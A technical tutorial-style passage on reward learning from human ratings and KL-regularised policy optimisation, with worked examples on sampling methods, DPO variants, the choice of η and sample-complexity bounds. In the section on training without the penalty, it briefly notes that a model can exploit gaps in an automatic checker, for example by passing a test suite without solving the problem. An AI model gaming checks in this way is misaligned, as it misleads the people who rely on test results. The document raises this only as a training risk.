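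### Other losses for ratings

Ratings usually come in a few ordered levels, so a developer could train the model to predict a probability for each score. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the actual score. For a table, this gives the same reward as least squares, because the fitted probabilities are the observed frequencies and their mean is the average rating. For correct/incorrect ratings, the prediction that minimises expected cross-entropy is also the mean, which is the probability of being correct.

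The methods differ when a model has to generalise across responses. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy treats the scores as unrelated categories, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. Suppose a rater gives a 3, and two models had each given that score a 20% chance. The first model put the other 80% on 4, and the second put it on 1. The cross-entropy loss is 1.61 for both. Their mean predictions are 3.8 and 1.4, so their squared errors are 0.64 and 2.56.

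Predicting a probability for each score has the advantage of showing whether a response that averages 3 always gets a 3 or gets a mixture of 1s and 5s. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for images that predicts these probabilities and uses the resulting mean score as the reward. A teacher model reasons in writing before it predicts, and a smaller model learns to give the same probabilities without the written reasoning.

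Ordinal regression takes the order of the scores into account without assuming equal steps between them. In the version called ordered logit, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* adapts to graded comparisons, the model gives each response a hidden score s, and thresholds ζ_1 < ζ_2 < … divide the scale into levels. The probability of a rating of k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ_k − s))).

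Training fits the thresholds along with the scores and requires a penalty on large values. Without the penalty, if every example's score falls between the right thresholds, scaling up all the scores and thresholds keeps reducing the loss, so there is no finite solution.

As the hidden score s rises, the expected rating levels off near the top of the scale. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, hidden scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 give expected ratings of 3.00, 3.95, 4.68 and 4.94. Using s as the reward instead of the expected rating therefore gives much more weight to differences near the top. That may be sensible if raters rarely distinguish between excellent responses, but it changes the objective. To stay with the bandit theory, the developer can compute the expected rating from the rating probabilities and use that as the reward.

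Ordinal regression can work well in practice. *WildReward* (2026) used it to train reward models on everyday conversations with users. The models were well calibrated on a set of response pairs from RM-Bench. After the gap between two scores was rescaled into a confidence, this confidence matched how often the higher-scoring response was better.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) goes further and uses only the order of the rating levels. Its method takes one example from each level, ranks the examples by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between rank and level. Raters can then add or merge levels freely. But many reward functions produce the same ranking, so the method can't reliably recover the size of the differences in reward, which the planning step needs.

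Least squares is the natural default for a developer who wants to use the theory in this field, because it estimates the expected rating directly and the bound applies to it. An ordinal loss is easiest to justify when the steps on the rating scale are clearly unequal.

### Weighting noisy ratings

Ordinary least squares counts all ratings equally, even though raters may agree closely on arithmetic questions and disagree widely about poems. If the noise levels are known, dividing each squared error by its noise variance gives more precise estimates. For example, if two ratings of the same quantity have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, their plain average has a typical error of 0.16, which is worse than using the better rating alone. Weighting them by inverse variance reduces the error to 0.095.

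For a table, weighting whole prompts changes nothing, because each response has its own average. It matters when the model shares parameters between prompts.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the noise levels, which can introduce bias. Ratings near the top of the scale vary little because they can't go higher. If the developer estimates the variance from the same few ratings used to fit the model, responses that happened to get all 5s would look precise and receive too much weight. Collecting more ratings for the noisier prompts is safer, though it costs more.

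### Clipping to the known range

If ratings lie between 0 and 1, so does R*, but a linear model or a network can predict values outside this range. The line fitted above predicts 1.25 for a response with ten worked examples. Clipping this to 1 brings the prediction closer to R* and can't increase the squared error on the ratings, so the argument for the bound still works. Zhao and colleagues mention clipping as a way to keep learned rewards within the range B that their analysis assumes.

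Clipping limits the size of an error but doesn't remove it. If the response with ten examples is really worth 0.2, a prediction of 1 still makes it look better than C. Clipping also gives the same reward to every response whose prediction was above 1, so the rewards no longer distinguish between those responses.

### Using old ratings as well as new ones

When a second batch of ratings arrives, the developer can fit the reward to both batches or only to the new one. Both algorithms of Zhao and colleagues pool all the data. Suppose the second batch has 40 ratings of responses from the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), in exactly those proportions. With σ = 0.25, the typical errors of the averages are:

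| Data used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only (24, 12 and 4 ratings) | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| Second batch only (16, 12 and 12) | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Both (40, 24 and 16) | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.063 |

The policy that produced the second batch depends on the first batch's ratings, so the two batches aren't independent. The bound on S still holds because it only requires each rating's noise to average zero given everything before it. Since S is a sum of squares over both batches, the same bound applies to each batch separately. The pooled fit is therefore accurate on average under both policies, whereas a fit to the second batch alone has no such guarantee for responses from π_0.

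Pooling assumes that R* stays the same. If raters' standards have drifted, fitting only the new batch may be better, unless the developer has re-rated enough old responses to correct for the shift.

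## Computing the policy from the fitted reward

The developer now has a fitted reward R̂ and wants the policy that maximises the regularised objective with R̂ in place of R*. For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

π(a|x) = π_0(a|x) · exp(ηR̂(x, a)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_0(a|x) · exp(ηR̂(x, a)).

The policy multiplies each response's probability under π_0 by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

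### Deriving the formula

For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(a) R̂(a) − (1/η) Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π_0(a)].

Since R̂(a) equals (1/η) log exp(ηR̂(a)), the two sums combine into one:

−(1/η) Σ π(a) log[π(a) / (π_0(a) exp(ηR̂(a)))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is Z times the policy in the formula above. If we call that policy π_R̂ and take Z out of the sum, the objective becomes

(1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π_R̂).

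The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π = π_R̂ and positive otherwise, so π_R̂ is the only maximiser and the maximum is (1/η) log Z. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues states both results as a lemma, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the same rewriting to explain why training on preferences works.

If we replace R̂ with the true reward, the derivation also shows that the suboptimality gap of any policy π is exactly (1/η) KL(π‖π*). The next section uses this to work out how much suboptimality an error in R̂ causes.

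### The example at η = 4

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| π_0 · exp(4R*) | 2.97 | 3.31 | 3.66 | Z = 9.94 |
| Best policy π* | 0.299 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 1 |
| π_0 · exp(4R̂) | 2.69 | 3.65 | 2.01 | Z = 8.35 |
| Policy from the fitted reward | 0.322 | 0.438 | 0.240 | 1 |

The best policy has J = (1/4) log 9.94 = 0.574. The policy from the fitted reward gives C less often than it should, because the four ratings of C were too low on average. Its true J is 0.564, which is 0.010 below the best, whereas the starting model was 0.064 below. The developer can't see these true values of J. Applying the formula for the best policy's J to R̂ instead gives (1/4) log 8.35 = 0.531.

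Rewards affect the policy only through their differences. C's true reward is 0.5 higher than A's, which multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4.

The formula also limits how far the policy can move from π_0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^η times as likely as it was under π_0, which is about 55 times at η = 4. A response that has zero probability under π_0 still has zero probability under the new policy.

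### Why the theory assumes this step

Z is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to list, even at 200 tokens. Knowing Z wouldn't be enough either, because a language model writes one token at a time. To follow the formula exactly, it would have to multiply π_0's probability for each next token by the average of exp(ηR̂) over all the ways π_0 might finish the response from there.

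Z is also the average of exp(ηR̂) over responses from π_0, so a developer could try to estimate it by sampling. But rare responses with very high rewards can dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and η = 10, a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Rewards between 0 and 1 are easier, since exp(ηR̂) can't exceed about 22,000 at the same η.

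The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues therefore leaves this step to the planning oracle. This separates the question of how many ratings a developer needs from how much computation planning takes. The paper mentions rejection sampling and iterative preference learning as practical approximations.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from the exact policy without computing Z:

1. Sample a response a from π_0.
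2. Accept it with probability exp(η(R̂(a) − R̂max)), where R̂max is the highest fitted reward of any response to the prompt.
3. If it is rejected, go back to step 1.

The probability of sampling a response and then accepting it is proportional to π_0(a) · exp(ηR̂(a)), so accepted responses follow the distribution given by the formula. In the example, the acceptance probabilities are 0.223 for A, 0.607 for B and 1 for C. Out of 1,000 draws, the procedure accepts about 134 As, 182 Bs and 100 Cs, in the same proportions as the table.

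That is about 2.4 draws per accepted response. At η = 20 it takes 8 draws on average, and however weak the penalty gets, the average never exceeds 10, because one draw in ten is C. A real language model might give its best response only once in a million draws. In a case worked out by Xiong and colleagues, where typical responses score 1 below the best and η = 10, roughly one draw in 22,000 is accepted.

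One proposal is to reach the target through a series of policies with gradually increasing η. In one example, 11 steps would raise the acceptance rate at each step to about 40%. This only saves computation if the developer trains a model to imitate each intermediate policy. Otherwise every response has to pass all 11 tests, and the overall acceptance rate is as low as before.

R̂max is also unknown. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, sampled 64 responses to each prompt, used the highest reward among them as the maximum, and kept 8. With so few candidates, the accepted responses can only roughly follow the formula. The team also sampled at a reduced temperature and from only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so the candidates didn't come exactly from π_0.

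It still worked well as a source of training data. The team paired up the accepted responses, had a reward model pick the better one in each pair, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the results. When human raters chose the best of three summaries of a Reddit post, they picked this model's summary 48% of the time, compared with 21% for a model trained directly on the original human comparisons and 10% for a model trained on pairs sampled without the acceptance step.

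Practitioners often use "rejection sampling" to mean a different procedure, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as scoring several responses with a reward model and fine-tuning on the top ones. This procedure has no random acceptance step and isn't designed to produce the policy in the formula.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from π_0 and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the returned response. The probability of returning a is F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ, where F(a) is the probability that a response from π_0 scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. In the example, best-of-n returns A only if all n draws are A, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. It returns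 C if any draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from π_0 | log n − (n − 1)/n | J at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with R̂ | 0.322 | 0.438 | 0.240 | 0.176 | | 0.564 |
| Best of 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.121 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| Best of 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.522 | 0.636 | 0.547 |
| Best of 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.617 | 1.835 | 0.440 |

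Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If R̂ for C fell from 0.75 to 0.63, the formula would give C a lower probability, but the probabilities under best-of-n would not change.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from π_0, although many papers had reported it as the exact value. In the example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.303, while the bound grows with n, reaching 5.9 at n = 1,000. The bound is close to the true divergence when every response is so unlikely that the n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is common for long answers.

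More draws also give the reward model more chances to be wrong. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under π_0. So if R̂ has a mean squared error of v on responses from π_0, it has an error of at most nv on the responses that best-of-n returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss in true reward, ignoring the KL penalty, by roughly

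C/n + √(nv),

up to constants and logarithms. C measures how well π_0 covers the responses of a good policy. The first term falls as n grows because a good response is more likely to turn up. The second rises, and the paper proves that in some cases the actual loss rises with it.

One test of this used GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, with Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model and n = 8,192. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the starting model, but with a better 7-billion-parameter one it was 13.1% more accurate.

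Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The best policy is then π_0(a) · max(0, η(R̂(a) − λ)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the example, this gives (0.33, 0.465, 0.205). Probabilities now grow linearly with reward rather than exponentially, so the number of draws needed for rejection sampling is roughly proportional to η. For the KL policy, that number can grow like e^η.

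In the same two tests, the χ² method was 0.9% and 12.4% more accurate than the starting model. It prevented the damage from the weak reward model and did about as well as best-of-n with the good one. The comparison somewhat favours the χ² method, because the team reported its results at the best penalty strength but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

### Policy gradients

Rejection sampling and best-of-n leave the language model unchanged, so they need extra draws for every answer. Policy gradient methods train the model, which takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each answer takes only one draw.

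PPO samples responses from the current model and scores each one by its penalised reward:

R̂(x, a) − (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)].

Training makes responses more likely if they score above a baseline and less likely if they score below it. Before training, π equals π_0 and the score is R̂. As C becomes more likely, its penalty grows and its score falls. Under the policy in the formula, every response has the same score, (1/η) log Z. In the example this is 0.531, which is 0.375 + 0.156 for A and 0.75 − 0.219 for C. No response then scores above the baseline, so training doesn't make any of them more likely.

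PPO usually estimates its baseline with a separate value network, so training can require up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the value network, the reward model and a copy of π_0. Xiong and colleagues also describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to implementation details. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, avoids the value network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using their average reward as the baseline. It also adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

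Neither method guarantees that training reaches the policy in the formula. The network may be unable to represent that policy, or training may stop early. Training can also only reinforce responses that the model samples, so a good response with a one-in-a-million chance under π_0 will probably never be reinforced.

### Preference training against the fitted reward

For two responses to the same prompt, the formula implies

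log[π(a₁|x)/π_0(a₁|x)] − log[π(a₂|x)/π_0(a₂|x)] = η(R̂(x, a₁) − R̂(x, a₂)).

Z cancels in the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt because it is the same for both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to predict which response people preferred.

DPO can also serve as a planning method. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current model, uses R̂ instead of new human ratings to choose the winner of each pair, trains on these pairs, and repeats with the new model.

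If each winner is sampled with the Bradley–Terry probability under R̂, the policy in the formula minimises the DPO loss. If the response with the higher reward always wins, the labels lose the size of the reward difference, and the loss keeps falling as the model pushes the two probabilities further apart. REBEL avoids this by fitting the difference in log ratios directly to the difference in rewards.

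### Regressing ratings on the policy

A developer with absolute ratings can go further and skip the separate reward model. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives

R(x, a) = V(x) + (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)], where V(x) = (1/η) log Z(x).

So a policy and one number per prompt together predict the reward of every response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, fit both to the ratings by least squares. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

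Σ (r_i − V(x_i) − (1/η) log[π(a_i|x_i)/π_0(a_i|x_i)])².

A second network learns V, which removes the need to compute Z. The paper proves that the best policy and its V are the only minimiser, provided the policy that produced the data can give exactly the same responses as π_0.

In the running example, DRO would give the same answer as the two separate steps. Two free probabilities and one value of V are enough to match the three average ratings exactly, so DRO would give V = 0.531 and the policy (0.322, 0.438, 0.240).

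V has to be accurate for each prompt. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO, an earlier method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, for treating Z as constant across a batch of prompts. Suppose V is fixed at 0.5 and nearly every response to an easy prompt earns a reward of 0.9. Training then pushes up the probability of all the rated responses, even mediocre ones, which lowers the probability of unrated responses. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO did better than KTO.

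DRO gives each response a single reward. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) extends DRO to several steps, so training can also use ratings of the individual steps in a solution.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid learning V by changing the reward. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of π_0's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, the quantiles of responses from π_0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were. Z is then the same for every prompt:

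Z = ∫₀¹ exp(ηq) dq = (e^η − 1)/η.

At η = 10, V is 0.770. The target policy makes a response at the 90th percentile about 3.7 times as likely as before and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely. The best response becomes 10 times as likely, and in general the largest increase is a factor of about η.

Replacing rewards with their quantiles changes the problem being solved. On a prompt where all responses are almost equally good, the quantiles still run from 0 to 1, so the policy changes as much as it would if the differences were large. The formula for Z also assumes evenly spread quantiles, so it is inaccurate when rewards take only a few values. In the example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and at η = 4 the formula gives 13.4, while the true Z is 23.1. The paper derives another version for such rewards.

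QRPO also needs more than one rating per prompt. Before training, the developer samples several responses from π_0 for each prompt and scores them all to estimate the quantiles. Scoring is cheap with an automatic checker or an existing reward model, but expensive with human raters.

For the coding experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LeetCode problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed.

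| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8% |
| SimPO (preferences, adjusted for length) | 22.3% |
| REBEL (differences in reward) | 26.1% |
| DPO (preferences) | 30.2% |
| QRPO (absolute rewards) | 32.7% |

QRPO came first, 2.5 points ahead of DPO. This lead is slightly larger than their reported error margins combined (1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO). REBEL also uses the size of the rewards but did worse than DPO, so using reward size doesn't explain QRPO's lead on its own. On chat tasks, QRPO and REBEL favoured long answers less than DPO and SimPO did.

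One argument for keeping the reward model separate is that fitting it may take fewer ratings. The number needed depends on the complexity of the function being fitted, and in direct regression that function is the whole language model. Xiong and colleagues point out that judging whether a text is polite takes a much simpler function than writing polite text. A separate reward model can also score new responses without further human work, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

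### Choosing η

In the theory, η is part of the objective J, so changing η changes what J measures. A developer therefore can't choose η by comparing values of J. In practice, developers try several values of η and compare the resulting models on held-out prompts.

The right value of η depends on how far R̂ can be trusted. The next table shows the formula's results with the fitted rewards at several values of η. For the last column, we assume that C's true reward is only 0.2, far below its fitted reward.

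| η | Policy (A, B, C) | KL from π_0 | True reward if C is worth 0.9 | True reward if C is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0 | 0.510 | 0.440 |
| 1 | (0.531, 0.341, 0.129) | 0.011 | 0.532 | 0.442 |
| 4 | (0.322, 0.438, 0.240) | 0.176 | 0.608 | 0.439 |
| 20 | (0.003, 0.197, 0.800) | 1.567 | 0.840 | 0.279 |

If the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly, weakening the penalty raises the true reward. If the fitted reward is wrong about C, the true reward rises slightly as the penalty weakens, then falls well below the starting model's. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the penalty in their acceptance rule. Of four settings, η = 2 worked best, ahead of stronger and weaker penalties and no penalty.

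Values of η from different papers aren't directly comparable, because η multiplies the reward. Rewards from 1 to 5 with η = 1 give the same policy as those rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 with η = 4. Liu and colleagues measured rewards in log-odds, so their η = 2 is little help in choosing η for ratings between 0 and 1.

A larger η also makes learning harder, up to a threshold. For K responses and T rounds, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* places this threshold at η = √(T/K), which is 10 for three responses and 300 rounds. Below the threshold, the regret bound is proportional to ηK and grows only logarithmically with T. Above it, the bound is about √(KT), the same as with no penalty.

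### Training without the penalty

Several training methods for reasoning models omit the KL term, including ByteDance's DAPO and Mistral's Magistral, both from 2025. One reason is that an automatic checker replaces the fitted reward. A reward model becomes unreliable on responses unlike its training data, but a program that compares a final answer with the known solution works equally well on any response. Another reason is that learning to reason at length takes the model far from π_0 anyway. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a copy of π_0 during training.

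The formula shows when the penalty really gets in the way. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and π_0 is correct with probability p. The best regularised policy is then correct with probability

p·e^η / (1 − p + p·e^η).

If p is 20%, a penalty with η = 4 still allows a success rate of 93%. If p is one in a million, the same penalty limits the success rate to about one in 18,000. Reaching one half would require η ≈ 13.8. So removing the penalty matters most for problems that the starting model almost never solves.

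Dropping the regularisation also removes a safeguard against the model exploiting gaps in the checker. For example, a program can pass a test suite without solving the general problem. Other abilities may suffer too. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues cites a case in which preference training without regularisation lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks.

Some developers keep a penalty but replace π_0 after each round with the latest model. The exponential factors then multiply across rounds. If the fitted reward R̂ stays the same, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_0 · exp(tηR̂), so five rounds at η = 4 have the same effect as one round at η = 20. Xiong and colleagues note that such methods in effect maximise the reward without a penalty. Their own method keeps π_0 as the reference throughout.

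Without any penalty, much of the theory in this section no longer applies. As η grows, the formula approaches π_0 restricted to the responses with the highest reward. If the reward comes from a checker, this limit produces correct answers in the same relative proportions as π_0. But at exactly zero penalty, every policy that is always correct is equally good, including one that gives a single memorised answer, so the training algorithm determines which one the model learns. Direct regression also stops working, because the term that links the policy to the ratings disappears.

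Without the KL penalty, the contextual bandit model still applies and the least-squares error bound still holds, since neither involves the penalty. The fast learning rates no longer hold because their bounds grow with η, and the number of ratings needed returns to the order of 1/ε². The e^η limit on how much likelier a response can become also disappears, so ratings of π_0's responses may provide very little information about the final policy's responses.

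## Sampling in two stages, and how many ratings that takes

The policy computed from the first forty ratings gives C 24% of the time, compared with 10% for π_0. This makes it a better source of new ratings as well as a better model, because C is the response whose reward the developer knows least precisely. The two-stage algorithm in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues takes advantage of this:

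1. Draw m prompts, sample one response to each from π_0, and collect a rating for every response.
2. Fit a first reward function, R̂_mid, to these m ratings by least squares.
3. Use the planning oracle to compute the intermediate policy π_mid, which is proportional to π_0 · exp(ηR̂_mid).
4. Draw n new prompts, sample one response to each from π_mid, and collect ratings for these too.
5. Fit the final reward function R̂ to all m + n ratings.
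6. Use the planning oracle again to compute the final policy π̂, which is proportional to π_0 · exp(ηR̂).

The penalty in step 6 still refers to π_0, not π_mid. The algorithm also does not use uncertainty about rewards to choose which responses to sample. C gets more ratings in the second stage only because its fitted reward is high.

Raters work in two batches, and the model doesn't change during either one. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with hybrid algorithms, which may need as many rounds of new feedback as there are possible responses.

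### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Let Δ = R̂ − R* be the error of the fitted reward. For γ between 0 and 1, let π_γ be the policy that the planning oracle returns for the reward R* + γΔ. At γ = 0 this is the best policy π*, and at γ = 1 it is the final policy π̂. For a single prompt, the suboptimality gap is then exactly

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*) = η ∫₀¹ γ Var_{π_γ}(Δ) dγ.

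With many prompts, the gap is the average of this over prompts.

The first equality comes from the derivation of the policy formula in the previous section. For the second, start from the formula for π_γ in terms of π*:

π_γ(a) = π*(a) · exp(ηγΔ(a)) / E_π*[exp(ηγΔ)].

Taking logarithms and averaging over π_γ gives

KL(π_γ‖π*) = ηγ E_{π_γ}[Δ] − log E_π*[exp(ηγΔ)].

We differentiate with respect to γ. The derivative of the last term is ηE_{π_γ}[Δ], which cancels part of the derivative of the first. The derivative of E_{π_γ}[Δ] is η Var_{π_γ}(Δ), so η²γ Var_{π_γ}(Δ) remains. Integrating from 0 to 1 and dividing by η gives the result. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) prove the same identity in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, where they analyse problems with several steps.

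In the example, the errors after forty ratings are −0.025 for A, +0.025 for B and −0.15 for C. Their variance is 0.0057 under π* and 0.0048 under π̂, and the integral gives a gap of 0.0103. If the variance were the same at every γ, the gap would be exactly η/2 times that variance.

Variance is quadratic in the errors, so halving every error divides the variance by four. The gap falls by slightly less than a factor of four, to 0.0027, because the policies π_γ also change.

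The penalty makes this possible. With it, the best policy spreads probability over several responses, and J is smooth around its maximum. A small reward error therefore shifts the policy by a proportional amount, which lowers J only in proportion to the square of that shift. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response. A small error then either changes nothing or makes the policy switch to a different response, which lowers the reward by the full difference between the two.

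The variance also ignores any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, since such an error doesn't change the policy.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this result with a single intermediate γ instead of an integral. The formula in the main text of their paper leaves out the factor γ, although the proof in the appendix includes it. In the example, the main-text formula would give a gap of at least 0.019 whatever the value of γ, nearly twice the true figure. The slip does no harm, because the rest of the proof only uses the inequality

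J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_{π_γ}[Δ²] for some γ between 0 and 1,

which holds either way.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a tighter bound that involves only the final policy. If the largest and smallest errors differ by at most 1/η, the gap is at most ¾ · η · Var_π̂(Δ). In the example, they differ by 0.175, less than 1/η = 0.25, so the bound holds and equals 0.0144.

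### How much the second stage helps in the example

For small errors, the gap is about (η/2) Var_π*(Δ). If response a has k_a ratings and every rating has noise with standard deviation σ, the average gap is therefore about

(η/2) Σ π*(a)(1 − π*(a)) σ²/k_a.

The next table applies this to 80 ratings with σ = 0.25 and replaces each k_a by its expected value.

| Source of the 80 ratings | Expected ratings of C | Approximate average gap |
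|---|---|---|
| All from π_0 | 8 | 0.0053 |
| 40 from π_0, then 40 from π_mid | 13.6 | 0.0038 |
| All from π* | 29.5 | 0.0031 |

Nobody can sample from π* before learning it, so the last row only shows how much room for improvement there is. The second stage closes about two-thirds of the gap between π_0 and π*.

Even the best allocation of ratings among the responses would do little better than sampling from π*. Liu derives the best allocation for a related problem, in which rewards are known but the effects of actions are not. The same reasoning here gives an almost equal split among A, B and C, which would make the average gap less than 1% smaller than sampling from π* would.

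The saving is modest because C isn't very rare under π_0. It would be larger for a good response that π_0 gives one time in a thousand, provided the first stage gave that response a high enough fitted reward.

### What the older proofs lost

The older 1/ε² proofs, such as the one by Xiong and colleagues, began with the inequality

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[R* − R̂] + E_π̂[R̂ − R*].

This holds because π̂ maximises the regularised objective under R̂. The first term measures how much R̂ underrates the responses of the best policy, and the second measures how much it overrates those of the final policy.

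In the example, the two terms are 0.054 and −0.033. They largely cancel because π* and π̂ are similar and the same errors enter them with opposite signs. Their sum, 0.021, is about twice the true gap and is still quadratic in the errors.

The older proofs next bound each term separately by the average absolute error |R̂ − R*| under the relevant policy, which loses the cancellation.

| | Errors as fitted | All errors halved |
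|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.0103 | 0.0027 |
| Sum of the two terms | 0.0212 | 0.0055 |
| Each term bounded separately | 0.126 | 0.067 |

The separate bound is twelve times the true gap to begin with, and it falls by only about half when the errors halve.

The final step replaces errors under π* and π̂ with errors under π_0, the policy that generated the rated responses. If no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as π_0 does, the bound becomes 2C times the root-mean-square error under π_0. In the example, that is 2 × 10 × 0.053 = 1.06, which is more than the range of the rewards. The root-mean-square error shrinks like 1/√n, so a gap of ε requires on the order of C²/ε² ratings.

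### Three measures of coverage

Going from π_0 to other policies requires a measure of how much we can learn about other responses from ratings of π_0's responses, and the literature uses several such measures.

**Global coverage** is the largest value of π(a|x)/π_0(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. A policy can put all its probability on any response, so this is one divided by the smallest probability that π_0 gives to any response. In the example it is 1/0.1 = 10. A language model has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token responses, so at least one has a probability no higher than about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. Global coverage is then at least about 10⁹⁴⁰, which is too large to be useful.

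**Local KL-ball coverage** takes the same maximum, but only over policies whose KL divergence from π_0 is at most ρ. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it because the penalty already rules out policies very far from π_0. In the example, with ρ = 0.51, a policy can make C at most five times as likely as π_0 does, so the coefficient falls from 10 to 5.

Song and colleagues point out that this measure can still be enormous. Suppose a policy raises a response's probability from one in 10²⁰ to one in 100. The ratio is 10¹⁸, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.4, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio and gives this response a weight of only 1%.

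**The coverage coefficient D²** depends on reward functions instead of policies. It is the smallest number for which any two functions R and R′ in the class satisfy

|R(x, a) − R′(x, a)|² ≤ D² · E_{π_0}[(R − R′)²]

for every prompt x and every response a that π_0 can give. The average on the right is over prompts and π_0's responses. If D² is small, two reward functions that agree on most of π_0's responses can't disagree much anywhere else. So D² converts a small average error into a small maximum error.

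For the three-response table, D² is 10, because two tables that differ by δ on C alone have an average squared difference of 0.1δ². In the linear model from the section on least squares, which predicts the reward from the number of worked examples, D² is lower, at 7.1, because ratings of A and B also provide information about C.

D² can be far smaller or far larger than global coverage. It can be modest even with 10⁹⁴⁰ responses if the reward model generalises well from a few features. But suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with its own table for A, B and C. Ratings on one prompt then give no information about the others, and D² is 10,000, while global coverage is still 10.

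For linear models with d features, Zhao and colleagues note that D² can be of order d, citing a classical result in experimental design. That result concerns the best possible sampling distribution, and π_0 need not be close to it. In the linear example, a policy that gave A and C half the time each would have a D² of 2, compared with 7.1 for π_0.

### The main result

Zhao and colleagues prove that the two-stage algorithm reaches a gap of order ε with high probability if

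- m is of order η²D² · B² log(N/δ), and
- n is of order (η/ε) · B² log(N/δ).

As before, ratings lie between 0 and B, N is the covering number of the reward class, and δ sets the probability of failure. Without B and the logarithm, the total number of ratings is η²D² + η/ε.

The proof uses the first stage to bring every reward error down to at most 1/η. The least-squares bound shows that, once m is large enough, the mean squared error under π_0 is at most 1/(η²D²). Multiplying by D² gives a squared error of at most 1/η² on every response. This bound holds for both R̂_mid and the final R̂, because step 5 includes the first-stage ratings in the fit.

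In the example, this limits every error to √(10 × 0.0028), or about 0.17. That is below 1/η = 0.25, so the first forty ratings were enough.

The threshold is 1/η because η multiplies rewards inside the exponential. If R̂_mid and R̂ are both within 1/η of R*, then R̂_mid is within 2/η of every reward R* + γΔ. Replacing one reward with the other changes both π_0(a) · exp(η × reward) and the normalising sum Z by a factor of at most e². So no response is more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under π_γ as under π_mid. In the example, the largest ratio between π* and π_mid is 1.5.

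The second stage then needs to make R̂ accurate only on responses from π_mid, which is exactly where its ratings come from. The mean squared error there falls like 1/n. Combined with the quadratic bound, this gives

gap ≤ η · e⁴ · E_{π_mid}[Δ²], which is of order η/n.

Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes on the order of η/ε ratings in the second stage. The coverage of π_0 affects only the length of the first stage, which doesn't depend on ε.

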